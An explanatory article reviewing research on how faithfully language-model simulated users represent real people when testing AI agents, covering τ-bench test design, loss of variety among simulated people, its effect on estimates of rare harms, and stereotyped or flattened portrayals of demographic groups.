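# How faithfully language models stand in for human users when AI agents are tested

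## What simulated users do in an agent testbed

A simulated user is a language model that plays a human in conversation with an AI agent. Developers and researchers use simulated users to test agents that deal with people, such as customer-service agents, shopping assistants and tutors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that this had become the dominant way to run such tests at scale by 2026. They add that testers often assume, without checking, that simulated users behave like real people.

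A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this initial training, it will continue any text in any voice, rude or polite, informed or confused. Developers then turn it into a helpful assistant through a later stage called post-training. An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that let it look things up or change them, such as searching a customer's orders or cancelling a flight. The agent being tested is the candidate agent, and the testbed is the controlled environment in which it meets users and tasks. The user simulator is the combination of model, prompt and settings that produces simulated users. Its model is usually also a post-trained assistant, instructed to play the customer.

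### One test conversation

τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for Tool-Agent-User) came out in June 2024. Its maker is Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (2026), the announcement of the third version, the company calls the benchmark a de facto standard. The original has two parts, an online shop and an airline. The shop consists of a mock database of customers, products and orders, a set of tools for reading and changing that database, and a written policy that the agent must follow.

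Zhou and colleagues ran one of the shop's tasks, in which a customer returns an air purifier, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer and the later GPT-5.2 as the agent. Before the first message, the user simulator receives instructions that the agent never sees. They give the customer's name (Daiki Johnson) and ZIP code, and describe the air purifier as disappointing. The agent has a separate document, the shop's policy, which requires it to confirm the customer's identity by email address or by name and ZIP code. It may accept returns only on delivered orders. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

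The simulated customer greets the agent and states the complaint. The agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The customer gives the first two in a full sentence and apologizes for not remembering the order number. The agent finds the order anyway. The customer then confirms that only the air purifier is to be returned, asks for the refund through PayPal, and thanks the agent. The agent may now make the tool call that changes the order's status to "return requested".

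When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the state that the task's author specified in advance. In some tasks it also checks whether the agent told the customer a required fact. The conversation passes or fails on these checks alone, so a polite agent that returns the wrong item still fails. The success rate is the share of test conversations that pass.

The check is reliable only if its answer key is correct. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictions in the policy. A failed test can therefore be the fault of the agent, the simulated user or the test's author. Later versions corrected many of the known faults.

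### How later versions changed the customer

In the original benchmark, the simulated customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has a mock phone, with 30 functions that only the customer can operate. In one task, a program first switches on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card, and the customer then reports that the phone shows "No Service". The agent has to ask what the status bar shows, interpret the answer, and talk the customer through each repair. The task counts as solved if the phone ends up connected.

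Barres and colleagues also ran these tasks without a customer, giving the agent every control. Success rates were 18 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for its o4-mini. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in dealing with the user, so the user's behaviour strongly affects the score.

The handset also constrained the simulator, because the phone's actual state determined what the customer could truthfully report. Human annotators found simulator errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations, but in only 16% of telecom ones. Errors serious enough to make the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The annotators checked whether the simulator followed its instructions, used its tools properly and continued the conversation naturally. They did not compare it with real customers, so a simulated user could pass these checks without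 behaving like one.

The third version, τ³-bench, added banking tasks and telephone calls in March 2026. For the banking tasks, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) scripts the customer's behaviour at the moments that decide the test and leaves the rest to the model. If the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, for example, the customer says that one of them was in a jacket pocket. The agent also has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best agent at release solved about 25.5% of the tasks, and by May 2026 Barres reported a best score of 37.4%.

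*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents with simulated callers in seven different voices. The callers cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and ring from noisy places. The tasks are the same as in the text version. Agents completed 31–51% of them when callers spoke politely, with American accents, from quiet rooms, and 26–38% under the more realistic conditions. Accents reduced performance the most, but the effect varied widely between agents. The performance of xAI's agent fell 38% from its level on clean audio, while Google's barely changed. Changing the callers can therefore alter both an agent's score and how it compares with competitors. Unlike a human caller, the simulator reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears.

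### What goes into the prompt

A simulated customer in τ²-bench works from general rules, a scenario and sometimes a persona. Every customer has the same general rules, which are to stick to the scenario, invent nothing, perform one action at a time, and "Disclose information progressively", which means waiting for the agent to ask.

The scenario sets out why the customer is calling, what the customer knows and does not know, and how to respond during the conversation. One shop customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel one item. If the shop cannot cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he wants to cancel nothing. The shop refunds cancelled orders to the original method of payment, so if Hernandez paid by credit card, the agent should leave the database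 unchanged, and it fails the test if it cancels anything.

The persona describes the person to play. Barres and colleagues wrote two, called "Easy" and "Hard". The "Easy" persona is a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills, who is friendly and patient and confirms each step. The "Hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who uses the phone mainly for calls, texts and photos of the grandchildren, finds terms like "VPN" baffling, needs constant reassurance, and worries that a reboot will delete the photos. Other testbeds use similar elements. In *VISTA*, a toolkit for testing agents on websites (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), each prompt combines a profile (demographics, preferences, personality, habits) with a goal and the background knowledge such a user would have.

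A persona is a few sentences long, and the model supplies everything those sentences leave out, such as how long the user's messages are and when the user loses patience. The τ²-bench results suggest that these defaults matter. As expected, agents tended to do better with the administrator persona than with the librarian. With no persona, they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse, so a simulator without a persona evidently doesn't behave like an average customer.

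### Conversing, judging and representing

The simulated user in τ-bench only supplies the messages that the agent must respond to, and τ-bench judges the agent by checking the database. In other testbeds, the simulated user also judges the agent by answering questions a company might ask a customer afterwards, such as whether the interaction was efficient, whether it went smoothly, and whether they would use the agent again. Some testers use a separate model as the judge. Lu and colleagues, for example, have one score each of the agent's replies for helpfulness, relevance and three other qualities.

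Representing a population is a different job because no single conversation can do it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ask whether simulation represents some groups of users better than others, a question that only makes sense for a whole set of simulated users. The set has to match the distribution of real users' behaviour, meaning how often each kind of answer or action occurs. Two distributions can have the same average but differ in spread, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

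Suppose that half of a shop's customers need two messages to settle their business and the other half need eight. The average is five and the standard deviation is three. If every simulated customer sends exactly five messages, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. An agent that loses track of the conversation after six messages would pass every simulated test and fail half of the real customers. In testbeds that simulate entire markets or societies, the main purpose of simulated people is to represent a population.

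A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly. It might converse well but rate the agent far too generously, or play one librarian convincingly but make a thousand customers all behave like the same person. Fidelity is how closely simulated users match real ones in a particular respect, so calling a simulator realistic means little without specifying that respect.

### Why testers use stand-ins

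The first reason to simulate users is to save money and time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls human conversations at the scale that testing requires "expensive and slow". In Barres and colleagues' set-up, the simulated customer cost about six cents per conversation, and one pass through all 279 tasks cost about $40, including the agent. A developer can afford to repeat that after every change to the agent.

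Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. A person who has returned the air purifier once knows how the conversation goes, whereas a simulated customer starts afresh each time with identical instructions. This lets testers change one thing and keep the rest the same, as Ray and colleagues did with accents and background noise. The repetition is not exact, because a language model can word the same request differently from one run to the next. Testers therefore run each task several times, and some report how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. No agent in Shi and colleagues' bank scored above 13.4% on that measure over four attempts.

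Simulated users also make testing safer. An untested agent may cancel the wrong flight or give a customer false information about a debt, but in a testbed the customer, the flight and the debt are all fictional. For a related reason, Lu and colleagues build mock versions of a company's systems, so that large-scale tests don't affect its live databases and websites.

Researchers had these motives for simulating users long before language models could play a customer. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) trained and tested a dialogue system on simulated users that worked through an agenda of things to say, following rules and probabilities (*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*).

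### What the tester wants to know

A tester uses simulated customers to learn how the agent would perform with real people and how it would affect them. The tester wants to know whether customers would get their refund, and also whether they would come away misled, worn out or out of pocket. For the tester to predict performance, the simulated users need outcome calibration, which is separate from sounding human. It means that the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people on the same tasks.

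In a comparison with 451 participants, Zhou and colleagues gave a person the same task as GPT-4o, returning an air purifier. The person typed just the name and ZIP code, not a full sentence, and the login failed. The person then tried a user ID and, when the agent asked which order it was, was not sure. The return took the person eight turns and GPT-4o three. Both customers read naturally enough, but only the person's conversation showed whether the agent could recover from a failed login and a vague answer.

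A single pair of transcripts, picked as an illustration, is weak evidence, and the failed login may have been bad luck. The same researchers also ran a small experiment that gives more direct evidence. They took 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer and rewrote its prompt to make it behave more like the people they had observed, by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, pushing back and showing frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, and the customer put less of its information into its first two messages. But it became less like people in other ways. It expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they do, and it changed its approach less often. The researchers' overall index of similarity to people, which also counts calibration, fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

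Calibration got worse with the rewritten prompt. The researchers grouped tasks of similar difficulty, took the gap in each group between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with people, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average, called the expected calibration error (ECE), rose from 18 percentage points with the original prompt (an ECE of 0.18) to 29 with the rewritten one (0.29). A tester who judged the two simulated customers only by how polite they were would have picked the one that gave the less accurate estimate of the agent's success rate, but fifty tasks and one model are too few to show that better prompts never help.

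## Too little variety among simulated people

Variance compression means that answers or behaviour vary less among simulated people than among real ones. In the earlier shop example, it hid an agent's failure in long conversations.

The early evidence comes from opinion surveys, where simulated answers can be compared with human ones. Bisbee and colleagues' *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) found that simulated respondents could match overall averages while losing much of the variation between individuals, according to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Much of the later research did not check for this problem. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026). Most of the studies compared averages with human data, but fewer than half assessed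 the spread of behaviour, and most of those found less of it than in people. In one game where players choose a number, GPT-4 most often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people did, but it chose other numbers far less often than people.

### 1,052 people and their simulations

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the fullest measurements in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first ran the study with GPT-4o, then rebuilt every simulation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a November 2026 revision that supersedes the original results.

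In the summer of 2024, 1,052 US adults each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer about their life story, work, health, money and politics. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

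In the retest, participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time on the 150 survey questions that counted towards the score. A simulation that reached that figure would predict people's answers as accurately as their own earlier answers do.

For each participant, the researchers built five simulations, each with different information in the prompt. One had only demographics (age, gender, race, party and ideology). Another had the participant's short self-description, much like the personas in agent testbeds. The other three had the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both. The prompts left out the answer the model had to predict, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

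Demographic prompts produced the participant's own answer 60.4% of the time, and self-descriptions 59.7%. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so these two prompts captured almost nothing about the individual. Survey answers and interviews each raised accuracy to about 69%, and the two together raised it to 72.8%. Interviews alone still reached 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

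Park and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews and surveys, paired with those participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. It reached 75.2% on participants it had not seen in training. When it was trained the same way on demographics instead of interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%.

### Eight distortions

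A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the sample as a whole. Park and colleagues therefore compared the simulated and human samples on eight measures taken from earlier criticisms of simulated respondents.

Three of the measures are calculated separately for each question. Mean bias is the absolute difference between the simulated and human averages, in human standard deviations. Variance compression is the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one, so 1 means an equal spread. Distributional distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution.

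Another three measures concern how answers are related. Over-constraint is the average strength of the correlation between answers to pairs of questions, from 0, where one answer doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where it fully determines the other. Dimensionality collapse is the share of the variation between people that a single underlying scale can account for. Ideological sorting is the average strength of the correlation between people's attitudes and their position on a liberal-to-conservative scale.

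Effect-size inflation is measured in the five experiments, in which different groups received different treatments. An effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Inflation is the simulated effect size divided by the human one, taking the median across the experiments. Hyper-rationality is measured in the games. It is how much closer simulated players came to the most profitable choice than people did, as a share of the stake.

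| Distortion | Demographics only | Surveys and interviews | Fine-tuned on surveys and interviews | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Variance compression | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distributional distance | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Over-constraint | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Dimensionality collapse | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Ideological sorting | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
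| Effect-size inflation | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Participants chose slightly more profitably the second time, so the human value for hyper-rationality is not zero. Surveys and interviews together closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on seven measures, but none of the gap on hyper-rationality. The median across all eight measures was 53.5%.

Simulated people based on short self-descriptions varied less than those based on demographics, with a standard deviation 0.56 times the human one. Agent testbeds may have the same problem, because their personas are usually a few sentences long.

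With demographic prompts, the simulated Americans differed mainly in their politics. A single scale accounted for 43% of the remaining variety, compared with 14% among the participants, and attitudes followed ideology about twice as closely as they do in people. A testbed that drew its users this way would contain fewer kinds of people than a relative spread of 0.70 suggests.

Compression also helps to explain the inflated experimental effects, because effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation among simulated people is 0.70 times that among real people, a treatment that shifts both by the same amount will look 1.4 times as strong in the simulation. In the four experiments with a clear human effect, Park and colleagues attribute about 54% of the inflation under demographic prompts, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the narrower spread, and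 the rest to treatments moving simulated people further than real ones. In an experiment on power and trust, where the human groups differed modestly, all 513 demographic simulations in one group chose a particular option and only one of the 539 in the other group did.

A developer who compares two versions of an agent on simulated users is running the same kind of experiment, and may see a decisive difference where real users would show a slight one. The developer may also plan too small a human trial. Based on the interview simulations, 3 to 20 people per group would have been enough to detect four of the effects, compared with 21 to 145 based on the human data. In the fifth experiment, people showed no detectable effect, but the demographic simulations produced a statistically significant one. Every prompted simulation exaggerated the effect in the four experiments where people showed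 a clear one, though five experiments are too few to say how large the exaggeration would be elsewhere.

The fine-tuned model did best overall, closing a median of 69.3% of the gaps, against 28% for the version trained on demographics alone. The fine-tuned model's perfect median on effect sizes overstates its accuracy, because it doubled the human effect in one experiment and predicted none in another where people showed a clear one. In the games, it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. It also depended on other people's answers to the same questions, which a developer testing a new agent usually doesn't have.

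Where such answers do exist, simulation may be unnecessary. The public 2022 General Social Survey came closer to the participants' distribution of answers than any prompted simulation did. About 7% of the survey's answers would have to change to match that distribution, compared with about 11% for the simulations given both surveys and interviews.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Survey questions are an easy test for a simulation built from survey answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder one. The researchers built "digital twins" of particular people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of false news, and asked the people and their twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part.

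The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged 0.20, so a twin's answers only weakly indicated whether its human would score higher or lower than other people. Peng and colleagues also asked the model the same questions without telling it anything about the person. Although each twin was based on five hundred of its human's answers, the twins were closer to these generic answers than to their own humans, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1.

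Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a better result. Their simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person being simulated 61% of the time. Simulations based on surveys and interviews agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic model (64%).

The studies' different questions are a more likely explanation than their different models, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no significant improvement. Park and colleagues asked about attitudes and circumstances close to those in the prompts, whereas many of the twins' questions put people in situations that their earlier answers hardly touched. Meeting an unfamiliar AI agent is such a situation, so a relative spread of 0.87 is probably optimistic for agent tests, even when each simulated user is based on a two-hour interview.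 Three of Park's team, including Park, have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Why the variety is lost

Some of the loss of variety comes from treating simulation as prediction. A model that fills the gaps in a persona with its best guess will give everyone with that persona the same answer. If a profile accounts for a quarter of the variance in some trait and the model makes the best possible guess for each profile, the simulated people will have only a quarter of the human variance, and therefore half the human standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

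When Park and colleagues ran the model 200 times with no information about the person, all 200 runs gave the same answer on 83% of the questions. Wu and colleagues call this default an "average persona".

Conventional statistical models also produce best guesses, so they can lose variety too. The one that Park and colleagues trained on survey answers and demographics had a relative spread of 0.85, about the same as the 0.87 of the richest prompted simulations. To avoid this loss, a simulator has to draw at random from the different people who could fit a description, in proportion to how common they are.

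Post-training makes such draws harder. Developers typically have people compare answers, learn a reward from those comparisons, and adjust the model to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. Skobelev and colleagues explain that the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose the original model would voice one opinion 60% of the time and another 40%. If raters slightly prefer the more common opinion, and its advantage in reward is twice *β*, its odds rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. The split becomes 92 to 8, so a slight preference among raters nearly removes a view that two people in five hold.

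Raters also seem to favour more typical answers, even over others that are equally correct, according to evidence that Skobelev and colleagues cite from Zhang and colleagues (2025). Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because it only measures the same preference more precisely.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured where variety is lost during training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a copy published after each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The version for everyday instructions kept 34% of the original model's variety. Of that original variety, it lost 38% when it learned to imitate example answers, 23% in training on preferences, and 5% in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards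 measurable success. The version for step-by-step reasoning kept 38% and lost most of the rest in the imitation stage, where its examples came from only two other models. Versions that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

Some of that loss is an improvement, since giving fewer wrong answers also reduces variety. But that can't explain the reasoning version's 78% loss on questions about contested values. These figures measure variety among repeated answers to one prompt, so they show that post-training narrows what a model will say, but not how much it narrows the differences between personas.

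Newer models may show even less variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the output of post-trained models varied less in meaning as the models got larger, and less still with more post-training examples. Park and colleagues' two models fit that pattern. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o had a relative spread of 0.94, close to the human value, while Opus 5.5 had 0.70.

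GPT-4o was nevertheless the worse simulator. Given the same demographic information, it matched participants' answers only 56.2% of the time, against 60.4% for Opus 5.5. Across two runs of its interview simulations, its answers agreed on only 79% of questions, compared with 96% for Opus 5.5, so some of its seemingly healthy spread was probably noise. The two models had different prompts, which makes the comparison less clean.

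Models do not always vary less than people. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two answers, that chance is 50%, and if a model splits 90 to 10, it is 82%. On three large surveys, three of the four small models they tested gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some of the models were more varied than human programmers before fine-tuning. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the task, so a tester cannot apply a figure such as 0.70 from one simulator to another.

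### Why a higher temperature does not restore human differences

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it makes unlikely words more likely, which can add variety among simulated people, but it only flattens the probabilities the model already has. The words keep the same ranking from most to least likely.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while people choose them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 70%, 22% and 7%. The answers are now more varied, but no temperature setting can make the third more likely than the second, even though people choose the third four times as often.

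More randomness also makes each simulated person less consistent, rather than making people differ more from one another. Suppose that real patients vary in how readily they trust medical advice, with a standard deviation of 1, while simulated patients have a standard deviation of 0.70. A tester adds random variation to every conversation until the standard deviation across single conversations is also 1. When each patient's trust is averaged over ten conversations, however, most of the added variation cancels out, and the standard deviation across patients is only 0.74. A simulated patient who is very trusting in one conversation can be sceptical in the next, so harms that build up in persistently trusting people hardly ever appear.

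A little more randomness would be realistic, since people are less consistent than the simulations. Opus 5.5 with surveys and interviews gave the same answer twice on 95% of the survey questions, compared with 80% for the participants. But this gap only reflects how much one person's answers change, not how much people differ from each other.

The direct evidence on temperature is also discouraging. Peng and colleagues got slightly better twins by lowering it from their default of 0.7 to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. The twins' correlation with people rose from 0.20 to 0.23. Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025) for the finding that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training. They also show that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. When the reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote stories, its variety of vocabulary was 0.80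 on their index, up from 0.23 for the original model, but its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A simulator can therefore phrase the same complaint in many ways without simulating different kinds of customers.

### What compression does to rare harms

Simulated users who vary less than real users can still give the right average success rate. If an agent's success rate falls steadily as users become less patient, the errors from leaving out the most and least patient users cancel out. The estimate goes wrong when the agent fails only with users whose impatience exceeds some threshold.

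Suppose a companion chatbot harms people who are unusually prone to emotional dependence. If this trait is normally distributed and the chatbot harms everyone more than two standard deviations above the mean, it harms about 228 in every 10,000 real users. Now suppose the simulated users have the same mean but only 0.70 of the human standard deviation. The same threshold is then 2/0.70, or about 2.86, of their standard deviations above the mean, and only about 21 in 10,000 exceed it. Testing with these simulated users would understate the rate of harm about elevenfold, even if each one reacted to the chatbot exactly as a real person with the same degree of the trait would.

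A test with 1,000 simulated users would find two cases on average, compared with 23 for 1,000 real users, and about one in eight of the simulated tests would find none. Testing more simulated users makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

The error is larger for rarer harms. If the threshold lay three standard deviations above the mean, the testbed would understate the harm's frequency about 150-fold. Simulations with a spread of 0.87, the figure for surveys and interviews together, would understate it about fivefold at that threshold and twofold at the lower one.

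Bias in the simulated mean can increase or reduce the error. Under demographic prompts, the mean is typically off by 0.31 standard deviations. If it is too low by that amount, the elevenfold error at the lower threshold becomes nearly fiftyfold, and if it is too high by that amount, the error falls to about threefold.

The 0.70 figure comes from survey questions. Nobody has established the corresponding figure for emotional dependence, and it could be much lower. On Park and colleagues' personality questions, demographic simulations had only 0.42 of the human spread. At that spread, about one simulated user in a million would cross the lower threshold, compared with one real user in 44.

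## Stereotyped groups and uneven accuracy between them

A tester can assign simulated users a race, age or nationality to learn how an agent would serve different kinds of customers. This only works if the simulated groups differ from one another as real groups do. Park and colleagues' simulated Americans did not meet this condition, since their attitudes followed ideology about twice as closely as real people's attitudes do. A simulated user is a caricature if it exaggerates the traits associated with its group instead of responding as a member of that group would.

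### Two tests for caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, turned this idea into something a program can measure. They started from a theory of drawn caricature, in which the artist exaggerates the features that set the sitter apart. They call a simulation a caricature if it shows both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the persona's text can be told apart from text by an unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the text dwells on the persona at the expense of the topic. For example, when GPT-4 wrote online comments about computers and electronics, it kept to the topic as "a person" but wrote about issues of identity as "a nonbinary person".

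To measure individuation, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as the persona and 100 as just "a person". They converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier on 80% of the comments to tell the two sets apart. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on the other 20%, where guessing would give 50%. In simulated interviews, the average score was above 95% for every persona.

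A high score is not a fault in itself, because real groups do hold different opinions. For the exaggeration score, GPT-4 also wrote as the persona with no topic at all. The researchers picked out the words that distinguish these texts from the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and used the words' embeddings to define a direction that runs from the topic to the persona. If *c* is the average similarity between a set of texts and that direction, then

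exaggeration = [*c*(persona and topic) − *c*(topic only)] / [*c*(persona only) − *c*(topic only)]

At 0, the persona discusses the topic as anyone would. At 1, the persona might as well have had no topic.

Across 15 personas and 30 subjects, with each subject in a general and a specific version, exaggeration in forum comments was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced much more exaggeration than specific ones. This is mildly reassuring for shop benchmarks, since returning an air purifier is a very specific topic. It is less reassuring for companion chatbots and health advisers, whose conversations are much more open-ended.

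The method compares GPT-4's outputs only with its other outputs, so if members of some group really bring up their identity more often, it will count an accurate simulation as a caricature. It can also miss stereotypes. Simulated women scored low on caricature, but when given no topic, GPT-4 had one of them praise her new vacuum cleaner.

### Groups as outsiders describe them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, made the missing comparison with people. They recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 then answered from the perspective of each identity. The researchers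 used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons for each identity, the counts were only 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for nonbinary people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. In one example of the outsider's view, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and explained that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border.

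Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text, which seldom states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" mostly occurs in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people. If so, names should work better than labels, because names do appear alongside what people write. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers moved closer to those of Black participants, with a few exceptions. Names for White people helped less, and this method cannot be used for blindness, which names do not indicate.

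The models also flattened the groups, leaving out differences among their members. On nearly every measure, 100 simulated answers varied less than 100 human ones, and the two GPT models tended to use only three of the five response categories. Simulated nonbinary people complained in much the same terms that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant, who uses both "he" and "they", called the matter complicated. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced nonsense, and the answers still varied less than the human ones.

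Flattening and the outsider's view may both be worse for groups that appear rarely in the training text, though the evidence is thin. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) asked Bangladeshis, and seven models playing Bangladeshi personas, about politics, religion and gender. Annotators judged 87% of the human answers complete, compared with 62% for the best model, GPT-5. The weakest model scored 25% as a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 27% as a Buddhist, while no human group scored below 75%. These figures measure how complete the answers were, and a complete answer can still misrepresent the group.

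### Why simulated groups can be both too alike and too different

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often give similar answers when playing groups that disagree in real life. If models exaggerated these groups, their answers should differ even more than the real groups' answers do. The researchers used human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites to select pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, then had models play both groups in each pair. They compared real and simulated disagreement across the pairs, where a correlation close to 1 would mean that the pairs that disagreed most in real life also disagreed most in simulation. The highest correlation was 0.30, for a small model without post-training answering political questions, and the lowest was −0.37, for GPT-4o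 judging websites.

A month later, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reported the opposite. They gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. The measure is

*η*² = variance between groups / total variance

and runs from 0, where the group reveals nothing about the answer, to 1, where it determines the answer. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. These are extreme cases. Over all combinations of question and group, the median excess was mostly between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt.

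The two results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences, so simulated groups could be twice as far apart as real ones and still produce a correlation of zero if the differences fell in the wrong places. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also kept only pairs that disagreed strongly, which narrows the range of human disagreement and tends to weaken a correlation. Their results are better evidence that models misplace group differences than that models remove them.

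A model that gives every member of a group the group's most common answer can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. If 45%, 55% and 80% of people in three groups support a policy, simulated support will be 0%, 100% and 100%. The gap between the first two groups grows from 10 points to 100, while the 25-point gap between the second and third disappears. The simulation also loses all disagreement within each group.

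Reducing disagreement within groups can raise *η²* even when the groups move closer together. For example, group membership might explain 10% of the variation among real people. If a simulation halves the distance between the averages of two equally large groups but cuts the standard deviation within each to a quarter of its real value, membership will explain 31% of the variation among the simulated people.

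Giving the most common answer only partly explains why the models put too much weight on group membership. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also asked the models for the probability of each answer, which lets a model express disagreement within a group. This brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but the models still gave group membership too much weight. Their picture of the groups therefore seems to be exaggerated as well.

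The wording of the prompt also affects how stereotyped the answers are. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two small models and collected their word associations. One prompt told the models "You are a [identity]", and another asked them to predict how a group's members would respond. A classifier then judged which of two groups the words came from. When GPT-4o mini played Republicans and Democrats, the classifier was right 50.5% of the time, about chance. When the same model predicted what Republicans and Democrats would say, accuracy rose to 90.4%. For people, the corresponding figures were 49.3% and 65.0%. The classifier was also GPT-4o mini, which may recognize its own stereotypes more easily than human ones, but Llama gave the same pattern.

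Wording alone can't explain the conflicting results, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng's models were playing individuals and still exaggerated. The subject probably matters too. A model told to be a Republican has a stereotype to draw on when the subject is gender roles, but not when it is an inkblot, which has no established link with either party.

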